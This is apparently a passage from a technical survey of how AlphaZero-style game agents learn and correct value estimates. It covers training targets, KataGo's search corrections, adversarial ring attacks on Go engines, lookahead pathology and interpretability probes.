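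A few labels are wrong. If the agent resigns a position it could have drawn, every position in that game gets a false result. To limit these errors, Braun's program plays 20 per cent of games to the end even when the agent would have resigned. It uses those games to estimate how often a resignation would have been a mistake, and sets the resignation threshold so that the upper confidence limit on that rate is at most 2.5 per cent.

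### Patterns that training rarely reaches

Noise does the most harm where there are few examples. Braun's final run completed 3.25 million games. A pattern that arose once in 100,000 games would have appeared in about 32 of them. With a standard deviation of 0.81 per result, the average label for that pattern would have a standard error of 0.14. This estimate assumes the network can distinguish the pattern from more common, similar-looking positions with different results.

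The agent also influences which patterns stay rare. It tends to avoid positions it rates as bad, so if the network wrongly rates a pattern as losing, few games will contain the pattern and correct the error.

*Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* shows that the problem persists even in tic-tac-toe, which has fewer than 6,000 legal positions. The researchers trained AlphaZero for 500,000 games, with 25 simulations per move, and the agent learned to play perfectly. But when they compared its raw value with the true value of every legal position, they found many large errors, concentrated in positions that training had visited rarely or never. Some of these positions were wins that the network confidently rated as losses.

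The paper measures squared error, which runs from 0 to 4 on this scale. Its figures imply that about 4 per cent of all positions had a squared error above 3, so the raw value was off by more than 1.7. These mistakes had not shown up when the agent played perfectly with search, because a perfect player never needs to enter most of these positions.

### Training on the search value

The program could instead train the value output on the search value of the position, q. This label is available as soon as the search ends, and it averages hundreds of evaluations instead of relying on one result. A mixed target has the form

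target = (1 − λ)z + λq

where λ is the weight of the search value.

Cyanogenoid, a member of Leela's development team, argued for this in a 2018 post on Leela's blog, *Understanding Training against Q as Knowledge Distillation*. In knowledge distillation, a small "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Cyanogenoid pointed out that a network searching 800 nodes is stronger than the same network evaluating one, so the search can serve as the teacher and no separate, larger network is needed.

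The experiments tested distillation on a fixed collection of computer chess games. The teacher had 40 blocks of layers with 256 channels, and the student had 10 blocks with 128. After distillation, the student's policy loss, a measure of prediction error, was 1.546, compared with 1.591 for an identical network trained without a teacher and 1.496 for the teacher. The student's value error was also about halfway between theirs. A student of the same size as its teacher learned quickly but ended up no better, and perhaps slightly worse. This fits the argument that the teacher has to be stronger. However, the experiments did not train Leela on q in self-play, so the expected benefit there was an inference from the distillation results.

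Training on q alone is risky because q consists largely of the network's own estimates. Suppose the network overrates a type of position by 0.30, and the search removes only a tenth of the error. If the network then fits its target exactly, training on q leaves an error of 0.27 after one round and about 0.10 after ten. If the search instead made the error slightly worse, the error would grow each round. With equal weights on q and z, and results that are right on average, the error falls to 0.135 after one round and almost disappears after ten. The mixture also halves the standard deviation of the label compared with z alone.

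Cyanogenoid recommended a mixture for this reason, following earlier work at Oracle, and warned of a feedback loop leading to nonsensical values. Braun took a more cautious approach, raising λ to at most 0.10. Even if q had no noise, this would cut the label's variance by only 19 per cent. Braun did not measure the mixture's effect separately.

Search values are more clearly useful when a game has no result. Braun's program stops very long games, so their positions need a label from another source. Braun played some of these games on to the end and scored each candidate label against the eventual result, using the Brier score (lower is better). Early in training, a search of the position where the game was stopped scored 0.444, against 0.491 for a formula based on the material left on the board. Later, when the network had improved, the scores were 0.193 and 0.388. In games that ended in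 a win or loss, the search value had the right sign more than 98 per cent of the time at both stages.

### Greedy targets

The search value is less noisy than z, but its average still includes the inferior moves that the search explored. Willemsen and colleagues, who use the name soft-Z for training on q, compare it with targets that leave out more of these moves:

- **A0C** takes the highest action value at the root. This ignores the inferior moves at the root, but the action value is itself an average that includes inferior moves further down.
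- **A0GB**, the target that Willemsen and colleagues propose, follows the most-visited move at every position until it reaches the end of the tree. The value of the position at the end of that line becomes the label for the root. The name stands for AlphaZero with greedy backups.

The table compares these targets on the chess puzzle DsaGi. It uses the same simplified search as before, with 97 of 100 evaluations under the winning sacrifice, each with a value of +0.977. The target in the last row does not require a search tree.

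| Target | Label for the root of DsaGi |
|---|---|
| Result of the game, z | +1, 0 or −1 |
| Search value, q (soft-Z) | +0.93 |
| Half q and half z | +0.97 after a win, −0.04 after a loss |
| Highest action value (A0C) | +0.98 |
| End of the most-visited line (A0GB) | +0.98 |
| Best raw value among the children | +0.98 |

The network's raw value for this root is −0.679, so any target taken from the search would correct most of the error. But Sandmann and colleagues suspect that positions like this one never came up in Leela's training, in which case changing the target would not have helped.

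Greedy targets have lower bias but more noise. Each step down the most-visited line is based on fewer visits than the step before, and the last position may have only one evaluation. An error in that evaluation passes directly into the label, much as it would under the minimax rule.

Willemsen and colleagues first tested the targets on a small problem with a table in place of a network, so every position had its own stored value. A0GB found the optimal policy, but the original AlphaZero target did not. Since a table can represent the right values, the failure must have come from the target. With neural networks in Connect Four and the board game Breakthrough, soft-Z, A0C and A0GB all trained faster than the original target and led to stronger play. Soft-Z keeps much of the search's exploration, so part of the gain probably comes from lower noise.

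Search-based targets don't help everywhere. *Combining Off and On-Policy Training in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) added such targets to MuZero. In MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds, the new value target alone sped up early learning and raised the final reward. Elsewhere it had to be combined with the usual target. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole and receives a reward at every step, the new targets seemed to make it settle on a poor strategy. It resumed learning only as their weight fell towards zero. The researchers suggest that rewards at every step already make the usual target informative.

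Value iteration, the rival method that produced more accurate raw values than AlphaZero in the solved games, uses the simplest greedy target. The label for a position is the best raw value among its children:

target(s) = max over moves a of v(a)

Here v(a) takes the perspective of the player to move at s, and it equals the exact result if the game has ended. Each label assumes the best move, so the agent's random training moves affect only which positions it sees. The method also needs little compute. A label takes at most seven network evaluations in Connect Four and 49 in 7-by-7 Hex, while the strongest AlphaZero agent uses 512 simulations per move.

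Researchers had reason to expect instability because the network learns from its own estimates and from moves it would not choose. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* reports no divergence in 20 runs of each game. To explain this, the researchers hypothesize that the overestimates from taking a maximum change sign at each turn and partly cancel.

The researchers also applied the method to Othello and 9-by-9 Go, where no solver can check the values. Without tree search, the agent lost to MiniZero's published agents, which searched 200 simulations per move. But replacing MiniZero's values with the agent's, while keeping MiniZero's priors, made MiniZero's search stronger in both games at the same budget. This suggests that training on AlphaZero's labels leaves avoidable errors in the raw value, and that a search of 200 simulations doesn't fully correct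 them. Nobody has yet repeated the comparison in chess or full-size Go.

### Fresh searches of old positions

MuZero combines real results with search values in another way. In games with frequent rewards, such as Atari video games, it adds up the rewards from the next n moves and then adds the discounted search value of the position it has reached:

target = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿqₙ

The discount factor γ gives later rewards less weight, and qₙ is the search value after n moves. Using an estimate in place of the remaining results is called bootstrapping. In chess and Go, where only the final result counts, the original MuZero trained on z, as AlphaZero does.

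Stored search values go out of date as the network improves, so MuZero Reanalyze searches old positions again with newer weights. This updates the policy target, and also the value target if it includes a search value. It doesn't change z, the outcome of the old game.

Searching a position again uses computing time that could have gone into a new game, with new positions and a new result. Braun added policy-target refreshing to an earlier design of the chess program, then left it out when the storage system changed, without measuring whether it had been worth the computing time.

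### Policy and value outputs that contradict each other

AlphaZero trains its policy and value outputs on different targets, and nothing in the training penalises a contradiction between them. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* describes positions where the policy picks a winning move while the value output predicts a loss. To measure such contradictions, the researchers turn the children's raw values into a second set of move probabilities:

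π_v(a) = exp(v(a)) / Σ exp(v(b))

The sum covers all legal moves b. The researchers then compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's usual policy and π_v. This is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is zero if the two are identical.

The measure can show a divergence even when the two outputs agree completely, which matters when interpreting the results. Raw values always lie between −1 and +1, so π_v can't concentrate on one move. Suppose a Connect Four position has one winning move and six losing ones, and the network rates all seven exactly right. The winning move gets only 55 per cent of π_v. If the policy gives it 100 per cent, as it should, the divergence is still 0.59.

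The researchers propose two changes to training, which they combine under the name VISA-VIS:

- **Value-informed selection (VIS).** The agent sometimes draws its move from π_v instead of from the visit counts, choosing between the two rules at random. Its games then depend on both outputs.
- **Value-informed symmetric augmentation (VISA).** The program rotates or mirrors each position, or swaps the colours of the pieces, in ways that should leave its value unchanged apart from a possible change of sign. It stores the version whose raw value differs most from that of the original, together with the original.

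In tic-tac-toe, VIS cut the divergence by about half. VISA-VIS reduced the share of positions with a squared error above 3 to 0.6 per cent, about a seventh of AlphaZero's share. In rarely visited and unseen positions, the average squared error fell from 1.44 to 0.64.

For larger games, the researchers looked for weak spots. They had AlphaZero play 100,000 games against itself, choosing the move it rated worst at every turn, and collected the endgame positions where its squared error exceeded 1. They then scored both agents on these positions.

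| | 4-by-4 tic-tac-toe | Connect Four |
|---|---|---|
| Positions collected | 10,241 | 52,768 |
| Average squared error, AlphaZero | 2.63 | 2.36 |
| Average squared error, VISA-VIS | 1.20 | 1.29 |
| Divergence, AlphaZero | 1.41 | 0.975 |
| Divergence, VISA-VIS | 0.327 | 0.425 |

The comparison is biased towards VISA-VIS because the researchers selected positions that AlphaZero gets wrong. A second network with different mistakes would score better on them even if it were no more accurate overall. In 4-by-4 tic-tac-toe, the researchers reduced this problem by keeping only positions that three separately trained AlphaZero networks all misjudged. The tic-tac-toe results are stronger evidence because they cover every legal position. On the selected positions, VISA-VIS still has a root-mean-square error of about 1.1, which is more than the difference in value between a win and a draw.

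It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from agreement between the outputs. In the Connect Four example with one winning move, an agent sampling moves from π_v would choose a losing move 45 per cent of the time, so VIS adds a lot of exploration and exposes the network to more unusual positions. Another agent in the study, which started its games from random positions, had almost no high-error values left in tic-tac-toe, yet its two outputs still diverged more than AlphaZero's. Wider coverage of positions can therefore correct the values without making the outputs agree.

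### Starting games where the value is uncertain

The program can give the network more examples of certain positions by starting games from them. Games that start partway through also end sooner, so the same number of moves produces more independent results. Go-Exploit, the method in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, starts games from positions that the agent has already reached in play or in its search trees.

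In *Uncertainty-Guided Exploration for Efficient AlphaZero Training*, Cheng, Tsai and colleagues (2025) instead branch off from positions whose results are hard to predict. They measure this with the label change rate, which reflects how often independent games from the same position end differently. In a game without draws, if the player to move wins with probability p, two such games end differently with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50 per cent for an even position and 18 per cent when p is 0.9. The program first estimates the rate from the search value, then updates the estimate with observed results.

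At an uncertain position, the program plays several continuations, using moves that the search nearly chose, and averages their results into one label. Cheng and colleagues found that when a deeper search changed the best move, the new move had been among the top three runners-up 79 per cent of the time. Averaging ten independent results from an even position would reduce the label's standard deviation from 1 to about 0.32. Continuations that start with a weaker move may shift the average slightly, though, so the method could add some bias while reducing noise.

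Ten variations per game worked best. The method improved sample efficiency (how much the agent learns from a given amount of self-play) by 58.5 per cent early in training on 9-by-9 Go and by 47.3 per cent late in training on the full-size board.

*Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* chooses starting positions by the difference between the agent's evaluation and the actual result. (The paper calls this difference "regret", which here does not mean the move error described earlier.) An additional network learns to predict which positions have a large difference, and the program stores them for later games. Across 9-by-9 Go, 10-by-10 Othello and 11-by-11 Hex, the method beat AlphaZero by an average of 77 Elo points and Go-Exploit by 89. Go-Exploit therefore did slightly worse than plain AlphaZero in these tests, and the choice of starting positions mattered more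 than simply starting mid-game.

The method also helped an agent that had already trained for a long time. Its win rate against KataGo on 9-by-9 Go rose from 69.3 to 78.2 per cent, while further training with AlphaZero or Go-Exploit brought no improvement.

Such a rule is imperfect because a large distance between evaluation and result doesn't always mean that the network is wrong. An even position in a game without draws has a true expected result of 0, but every game from it ends in 1 or −1. Braun's program instead uses the difference between the raw value and the search value, which avoids the noise of a single result but misses any error present in both values. It starts about half of its games from stored positions and chooses 30 per cent of these at random so that the others don't dominate training.

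Zahavy and colleagues used the most direct method. They let AlphaZero practise from puzzle positions, and the share of the Penrose set that it solved rose from 3.64 to 96.23 per cent, or 51 of the 53 positions. The network could therefore learn values for fortresses and blocked positions, but ordinary self-play had not given it the right examples. Because the agent practised on puzzles like those in the test, the result tells us little about how it would handle rare patterns that nobody has collected.

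### Correcting a bias during the search

Training can't remove every error, so some engines also correct raw values while they search. KataGo's method, subtree value bias correction, suits a common situation in Go, in which the same local fight can appear in thousands of positions in the search tree, with different moves played elsewhere on the board. If the network misjudges the fight in one of these positions, it will probably misjudge it in the others too, so a plain average would repeat the error each time.

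The correction works as follows, in outline:

1. The program groups positions in the tree by the local pattern of stones around recent play.
2. For each position i that the search has explored further, it subtracts the average value found below the position, qᵢ, from the raw value, vᵢ. A positive difference means that the network was too optimistic.
3. It averages these differences within each group, giving more weight to positions with more visits below them, nᵢ.
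4. It subtracts a fraction of the group's average from the raw value of every position in the group, including new ones, and updates the averages higher in the tree.

With the settings in KataGo's example configuration file, KataGo's *gtp example*, the calculation is

bias = Σ nᵢ^0.85 (vᵢ − qᵢ) / Σ nᵢ^0.85

corrected value = v − 0.45 × bias

Suppose two positions share a pattern. The first has a raw value of +0.30, and 100 visits below it average +0.10. The second has a raw value of +0.20, and ten visits below it average +0.25. The bias is then +0.17, close to the first position's difference of +0.20 because that position has far more visits. For a third position with the same pattern and a raw value of +0.15, the search uses about +0.07 instead.

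The program subtracts only 45 per cent of the estimated bias. A fight may work in one position and fail in another because of a stone on the far side of the board, so the local pattern predicts the bias imperfectly. The correction also depends on the deeper search being more accurate than the raw value. If both have the same error, the difference between them is near zero and the correction does little.

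The forum announcement *KataGo v1.7.0 is released* estimated that a new search method gained perhaps 20 to 60 Elo points across many networks and settings. Its author noted that this loosely contradicted his earlier opinion about adding simple hand-designed rules to a neural network. In KataGo's *Releases*, the notes for version 1.8.0 introduce the bias correction by name and estimate its gain at 20 to 50 Elo points for searches in the middle thousands of playouts (KataGo's word for simulations). KataGo still used the method in October 2025, when version 1.16.4 stopped applying it to positions after a pass, since a pass adds no stone to the board.

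The same version added an experimental feature for interactive game analysis, which is off by default. If the user steps forward along a line until KataGo finds a move it had missed, the program can store the new evaluation. When the user steps back, the search of the earlier position is much more likely to find the move.

### Weighting evaluations by their predicted error

The standard search counts every evaluation once, however unreliable it is. KataGo's network also predicts how large its own error is likely to be, and the search uses the prediction to weight each evaluation:

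1. The network evaluates a new position and outputs a predicted error along with the value.
2. The program gives the evaluation a weight that falls as the predicted error rises. The example configuration sets the exponent to 1, so doubling the predicted error roughly halves the weight.
3. Each average in the tree becomes a weighted average, with the total weight in place of the number of visits.

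Suppose three evaluations of +0.60, +0.10 and +0.05 have predicted errors of 0.40, 0.10 and 0.10. Their plain average is +0.25. KataGo weights each evaluation in inverse proportion to its predicted error, so the first counts a quarter as much as each of the others and the average drops to +0.13. If the errors were independent, the most accurate average would weight by the inverse of the squared errors and give +0.09, so KataGo discounts the uncertain evaluation less than this ideal.

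The reported gain from uncertainty weighting is hard to separate from that of other changes. KataGo's notes for version 1.8.0 mention new network outputs that might improve the search later, and those for version 1.9.0 estimate that changes to the search algorithm added about 75 Elo points in total. Neither gives a separate figure for uncertainty weighting. Another setting in the configuration file gives moves with very bad values less weight relative to good ones, which addresses a weakness of plain averaging unrelated to the network's errors.

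Uncertainty weighting works only when the network predicts larger errors for difficult positions. If a network badly misjudged a position, as in the Go problem with the three-stone sacrifice, but predicted a small error, the weighting would increase the influence of the wrong value.

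## When the search value is the worse one

Search usually improves on the raw value, but it can leave a large error in place or create a new one. Most published reports of failures give only the search value, so they show that the search went wrong but not that the raw value was better.

### Right moves with a low prior

Plaskett's puzzle is a chess study in which White is behind in material but can force checkmate in 15 moves, starting with a knight check on f6. Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, gave Leela a corrected version of the position. After searching 60 million nodes, Leela had not found the mate. It rated the knight check at −5.60 pawns, equivalent to a 4.9 per cent chance of winning, although the true value is +1, a certain win.

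The check had a policy prior of 7.4 per cent and received 7.4 per cent of the nodes. A capture on e3 had a prior of 15.8 per cent and received 92.5 per cent of the nodes. The study does not report the capture's value or the raw value of the root.

The low prior explains only part of the failure. A share of 7.4 per cent is still about 4.4 million nodes. When the researchers played the check for Leela, it found the mate after 5.5 million nodes from the new position. If the check had kept its share, a search from the original position would have needed about 74 million to find it. Much of the delay came from further down the tree. In Leela's main line, White followed the solution for two moves, then promoted a pawn instead of playing the required bishop check, which sacrifices the knight and looks bad until the search reaches the mate.

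A very low prior can keep a move out of the search altogether. *Learning to Play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse Above World Champion Level* (Czech, Willig and colleagues, 2019) describes CrazyAra, which combines an AlphaZero-style search with a network trained on about 570,000 human games. In crazyhouse, players can drop pieces they have captured back onto the board as their own. In one position, White is well ahead in material but Black threatens mate. White can defend with a sequence of five exact moves, starting with a knight drop on e6. The policy gave the knight drop a prior of 0.0027 per cent, ranking it 53rd of 73 legal moves, and the standard search did not try it in the first 10,000 simulations.

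The PUCT formula can be used to estimate roughly how long the search would take to try the knight drop. CrazyAra gives untried moves a value of −1, and its exploration constant starts at 2.5 and grows slowly. For this test, the developers replaced the usual random noise with an equal addition to every root prior. If the addition had the same 25 per cent weight as the noise, it raised the knight drop's prior to about 0.34 per cent. The move's score would then climb from −1 to zero in about 10,000 simulations, compared with about 16 million with the original prior.

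The knight drop's action value jumped once the search tried it. The value then sank because later simulations chose the wrong follow-up moves, and their poor results lowered the average. It recovered to about +0.6 when the search found White's correct replies. White is winning after the drop, so the search value during the dip was less accurate than the first few evaluations.

The search recovered fastest when Czech and colleagues raised the priors of all unlikely checks, including this knight drop. An earlier version of CrazyAra had made the problem worse by discarding unpromising moves for the rest of the search. In slow games, it discarded a key defence against mate this way.

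### When the value output sees no difference

A low prior does little harm if the value output recognises the right move as soon as the search tries it. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, give Leela's raw outputs for three chess positions in which the policy prefers a wrong move:

| Position | Right move: prior, raw value | Policy's choice: prior, raw value | Result of search |
|---|---|---|---|
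| Mate in two | 16.0%, +0.588 | 60.7%, −0.276 | Finds the mate after 15 nodes |
| Pawn ending that imitates Nim | 20.7%, +0.806 | 50.4%, −0.632 | Finds the right move within a few nodes |
| Mate in five | 16.5%, +0.27 | 35.9%, +0.29 | Misses the mate after more than a million nodes |

The raw values better explain why only the last search failed. The prior can't explain it, because the right move has a similar prior in all three positions. In the first two positions, the value output strongly favours the right move, and a single visit is enough to show this. In the last, it rates the two moves almost equally, so the search has to look deeper to find the mate.

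In Nim, players take turns removing counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A simple calculation gives the right move, but it depends on whether certain totals are odd or even. Adding one counter can reverse the result, so a player who sees only part of the position can't tell who is winning. Such rules are hard for neural networks to learn. When Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style agent on Nim, it became proficient only with fewer than ten heaps. On larger boards, its value output was no better than random guessing, so searching more positions mostly added more uninformative values.

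Failures like the missed mate in five are uncommon in chess puzzles, and Leela's search solved almost all of the forgotten ones. More simulations will eventually overcome a low prior, but the search may have to overcome low priors at several moves in a row, which can take millions of nodes.

### Errors that a whole subtree shares

Averaging can't remove an error that the network makes in every position below a move. The clearest example comes from Go, where a player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it.

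Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker loses to amateurs but beats KataGo by building a small group, letting KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo's predicted chance of winning is usually above 99 per cent for most of such a game, and often collapses only one move before the capture.

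A simplified calculation shows why search is slow to correct this. Suppose the ring cannot be saved, but the network gives a value of +0.98 to every position where it is still on the board. If 10 per cent of the simulations reach a lost position that the network correctly values at −1, the average is still +0.78. The average turns negative only when about half of the simulations reach such a position.

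An earlier attack by the same researchers exploited an equally large error that a small search could fix. It tricked KataGo into passing while behind on points, and the attacker then passed too, ending the game. In 250 sampled games without search, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 per cent after its final move, but it lost 247 of the games. With 32 visits per move, it was no longer vulnerable, because the exact result was only two passes away and the search could reach it.

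The ring attack takes longer to play out. Wang and colleagues picked ten positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move, each at its last chance to win. They then repeated the search with larger budgets:

| Visits | Positions with a winning move ranked first |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

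More search helped KataGo, but after training against an opponent that searched more, the attacker set longer traps. The average number of moves between KataGo's last chance and the capture rose from 6.4 to 8.4. The researchers also tested five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move. Even with a billion visits, it chose a losing move in all five.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of training games from positions with such rings. This worked against the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network using 32 visits per move, but retrained attackers found new versions of the trap. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later networks in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, and the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, gives another result for one of those networks with more visits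 per move.

| KataGo network | Visits per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the new training | No search | 100% |
| | 4,096 | 97% |
| | 1 million | 82% |
| | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The rows for different networks aren't directly comparable, because each network faced a different attacker. The May 2024 network may be no weaker than the one from December 2023, since its attacker was better at beating large searches. For each network, more visits lowered the attacker's win rate, but no number of visits in the table removed the weakness.

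Tseng and colleagues also tested a vision transformer to see whether KataGo's convolutional design caused its vulnerability. With 65,536 visits per move, the transformer lost 78 per cent of its games to a ring attack. They then trained a KataGo network through nine rounds of attack and defence. With the same number of visits, it still lost 42 per cent of its games to the final attacker.

These positions seem to be rare when neither player is aiming for them. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier use of the trick. Once they had found it, a Go expert on the team used it without computer help to beat a leading KataGo-based program in 14 of 15 games. So an error that hardly affects a program's average strength can decide most games against an opponent who knows about it.

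### When deeper search chooses worse moves

More search can also make decisions worse even when the network has no systematic error. In the early 1980s, researchers found that deeper minimax search led to worse moves in artificial games. Dana Nau and others called this lookahead pathology.

Search can give the worse value in a small game where every position has two legal moves and is either won or lost for the player to move. A won position has exactly one winning move. Each position's evaluation has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong. In a won position, the agent evaluates the positions after its two moves, either directly or by minimax search, and guesses if the two values are equal.

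| Further levels searched below the two moves | Chance of choosing the winning move |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 2 | 83% |
| 4 | 73% |
| 6 | 64% |

To recognise a lost position, the search must correctly judge both moves out of it. One more level of search therefore raises the error rate for lost positions from 10 to 19 per cent, while the rate for won positions falls only slightly, from 10 to 9 per cent. Over several levels, both kinds of error become more common.

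The example depends on conditions that real games rarely meet in full. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, summarise later work by Nau and colleagues, who found that three conditions make minimax pathology worse:

- each position has many legal moves;
- nearby positions have largely unrelated true values;
- the evaluation can take only a few different values.

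In most real games, a good position tends to lead to other good positions, and this similarity can prevent pathology. Nau and colleagues found pathology in parts of chess and some versions of the board game Kalah, but it was not widespread.

Nguyen and Ramanujan looked for the same effect in Monte Carlo tree search. They built artificial games whose difficulty depends on a "critical rate". In a won position, at least one move keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with a probability equal to the critical rate. At a rate of 1, only one move keeps the win.

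Averaging can then hide the right move even if every evaluation is correct. With two legal moves in each position and a critical rate of 1, their formulas give these shares of positions that are won for the root player:

| Levels below the root's two moves | After the winning move | After the losing move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 31.3% |
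| 6 | 34.4% | 32.8% |

The difference between the two moves halves at each level. If a search spreads its visits evenly, most of its evaluations come from the deepest levels, where the moves look nearly the same. Comparing the first evaluation after each move would have given the right answer.

Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that this happens at a critical rate of 1 if the search explores widely enough. They studied UCT, an older selection rule that has no prior. It adds c × √(log N / n) to a move's average value, where N is the number of visits to the position and n the number to the move. For a search budget of N, their proof requires

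c ≥ √(N³ / (2 log N))

With values between 0 and 1, c must be at least about 330 for a search of 100 nodes and about 233,000 for 10,000 nodes, which is more exploration than any sensible program would use.

The experiments showed pathology at far lower settings. The researchers generated 500 games for each combination of settings and ran searches of 10 to 100,000 simulations, with evaluations modelled on Stockfish's. At a critical rate of 1, larger searches led to worse decisions for every exploration constant and number of legal moves tested. At 0.9, the effect appeared mainly with many legal moves and wide exploration, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared.

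Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated the critical rate for samples of about 20,000 chess positions, using Stockfish to decide which side was winning. About 40 to 50 per cent had a rate above 0.9. These figures probably overstate the danger, because the method ignores draws and counts even a tiny disadvantage as a loss. The rate also varies within a chess game, while in the artificial games it stays fixed throughout the tree.

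These experiments did not test PUCT with a trained network. That combination concentrates visits on a few promising lines, which avoids much of the even exploration that causes the problem. Still, real programs sometimes get worse with more search, as Leela did in some chess endgames and KataGo did in difficult Go endings. These Go endings have few correct moves, like a game with a high critical rate, but shared errors in the network could also explain KataGo's decline.

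In theory, UCT finds the best move if it runs long enough, but Nguyen and Ramanujan cite a proof that in the worst case this can take time that grows faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree. Detecting pathology in practice requires measuring accuracy at several search budgets, because comparing only a small search with a large one could miss a decline between them.

### Searching with a wrong model

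AlphaZero uses the rules of the game in its search, so every position in its tree could really arise. MuZero instead searches with a learned model, using the network's internal representations, and checks which moves are legal only at the root. Deeper in the tree, it can follow illegal moves or continue after the game has ended. It also uses predicted values where AlphaZero would use the exact results of finished games, so its value for a finished game can be wrong.

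*What Model Does MuZero Learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found that MuZero's model becomes unreliable when it evaluates policies unlike those in its training data. This limits how much the search can improve on the policy. The prior reduces the problem by directing the search towards moves for which the model is more accurate, but a strong prior can also keep the search from finding a good but unusual move.

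Prediction errors can build up over a line of moves. If a model had a 98 per cent chance of predicting each move's consequences correctly, it would get a ten-move line right 82 per cent of the time and a 30-move line right 55 per cent of the time. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei and colleagues found that MuZero's model becomes less accurate further into a simulation. MuZero still played well because planning corrected some of the errors. The model was better in 9-by-9 Go and Gomoku (five-in-a-row) than in Atari games. More simulations can average out isolated mistakes, but they can't include a consequence that the model hasn't learned to predict.

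A related problem arises when the environment changes after training. Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, trained AlphaZero agents to cross an 8-by-8 maze with two walls. Each wall had an opening at one end, and for the test they moved both openings to the opposite ends. The search used a correct model of the new maze, but the network's priors and values still fitted the old one.

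The standard agent did badly in the reversed mazes, even with larger search budgets. It wasted simulations walking into a wall where there had been an opening. Each attempt left it in the same square without a penalty, and the network still gave that square a high value. The value fell only because the search discounts future rewards by 5 per cent per step, so the value would take 14 useless steps to halve.

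Tamassia and Böhmer removed the search's exploration bonus, kept part of the tree from one move to the next, and stopped simulations from returning to a square they had already visited. With all three changes, the agent solved the reversed mazes even on a small budget and with the same outdated network. Without the rule against revisiting squares, its score dropped to nearly zero at every budget in the main tests. In a separate test with 512 nodes, the search still failed to get past the wall.

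The rules of standard chess and Go don't change between training and play, so an AlphaZero agent for these games doesn't face this problem. It matters more for agents that plan in the physical world. In Tamassia and Böhmer's opening example, a car has an up-to-date map, but its network was trained before one of the roads closed.

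## What an explanation of a move should cite

People who explain a move by an AlphaZero-style agent usually analyse one number and then talk about the agent as a whole. The number may be the root's raw value, an action value from the search, or something taken from the search's preferred line. An explanation can describe its number accurately and still give the wrong reason for the move. Two differences between methods therefore matter: which number they explain, and whether anyone has tested them against the moves the agent chooses with its search running.

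### Concepts that predict the raw value

McGrath and colleagues explain the network. They scored positions from 100,000 human games for chess concepts such as material, king safety and whether a player still has both bishops. At each of the network's 20 layers, they recorded the activations (internal numbers) and trained a simple linear model, called a probe, to predict a concept's score from them. One concept was the total score from Stockfish 8's evaluation function. After ten layers, the probe accounted for over 75 per cent of the variation in that score.

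A successful probe shows that a layer contains information about a concept, but the network may not use that information. A further analysis therefore predicts the raw value itself from the concepts:

v(s) ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

Here c₁, c₂ and so on are the concept scores of position s, and the weights w and the constant b come from fitting the formula to 100,000 positions. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and +1. With piece counts as the only concepts, the weights settled close to the piece values that beginners learn. With broader concepts, material gained weight first during training, followed by king safety, mobility and threats.

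These results describe the value output across many positions. McGrath and colleagues stress that their probes measure correlation, so a concept may predict an output because it tends to occur with something else the network uses. Neither analysis involved the search, so neither tested whether a concept affects the move the agent chooses after searching.

The probe's largest errors show how much an evaluation depends on the search around it. In 12 of the extreme cases, the probe's prediction favored White more than Stockfish's score did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore a capture in progress because its search follows exchanges further before evaluating. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to take the capture into account.

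An agent that plays without search is simpler to explain because its network's output leads directly to a move, with no search that might change the choice. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) looks for concepts in a network of this kind, built by Ruoss and colleagues.

### Concepts drawn from the search

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, start from the search. They compare the line of play that AlphaZero's search prefers with lines that it rejects, as judged by value estimates or visit counts. They then look for a direction in the network's activations along which the preferred line scores higher:

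minimise Σ|uᵢ| subject to u · z⁺(t) ≥ u · z⁻(t) at every depth t

The vector u represents the concept, and z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the activations after t moves of the preferred and rejected lines. Minimising the sum keeps most entries of u at zero, so the concept stays simple. The inequality is reversed for a concept that the preferred line avoids, such as the loss of a piece. Pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts are left out because the search may have chosen between them arbitrarily.

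In one example, most players would continue an attack on the king by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead plays its queen to c1, to regroup on the other side of the board. The root's raw value can't explain this choice, because it doesn't distinguish between moves.

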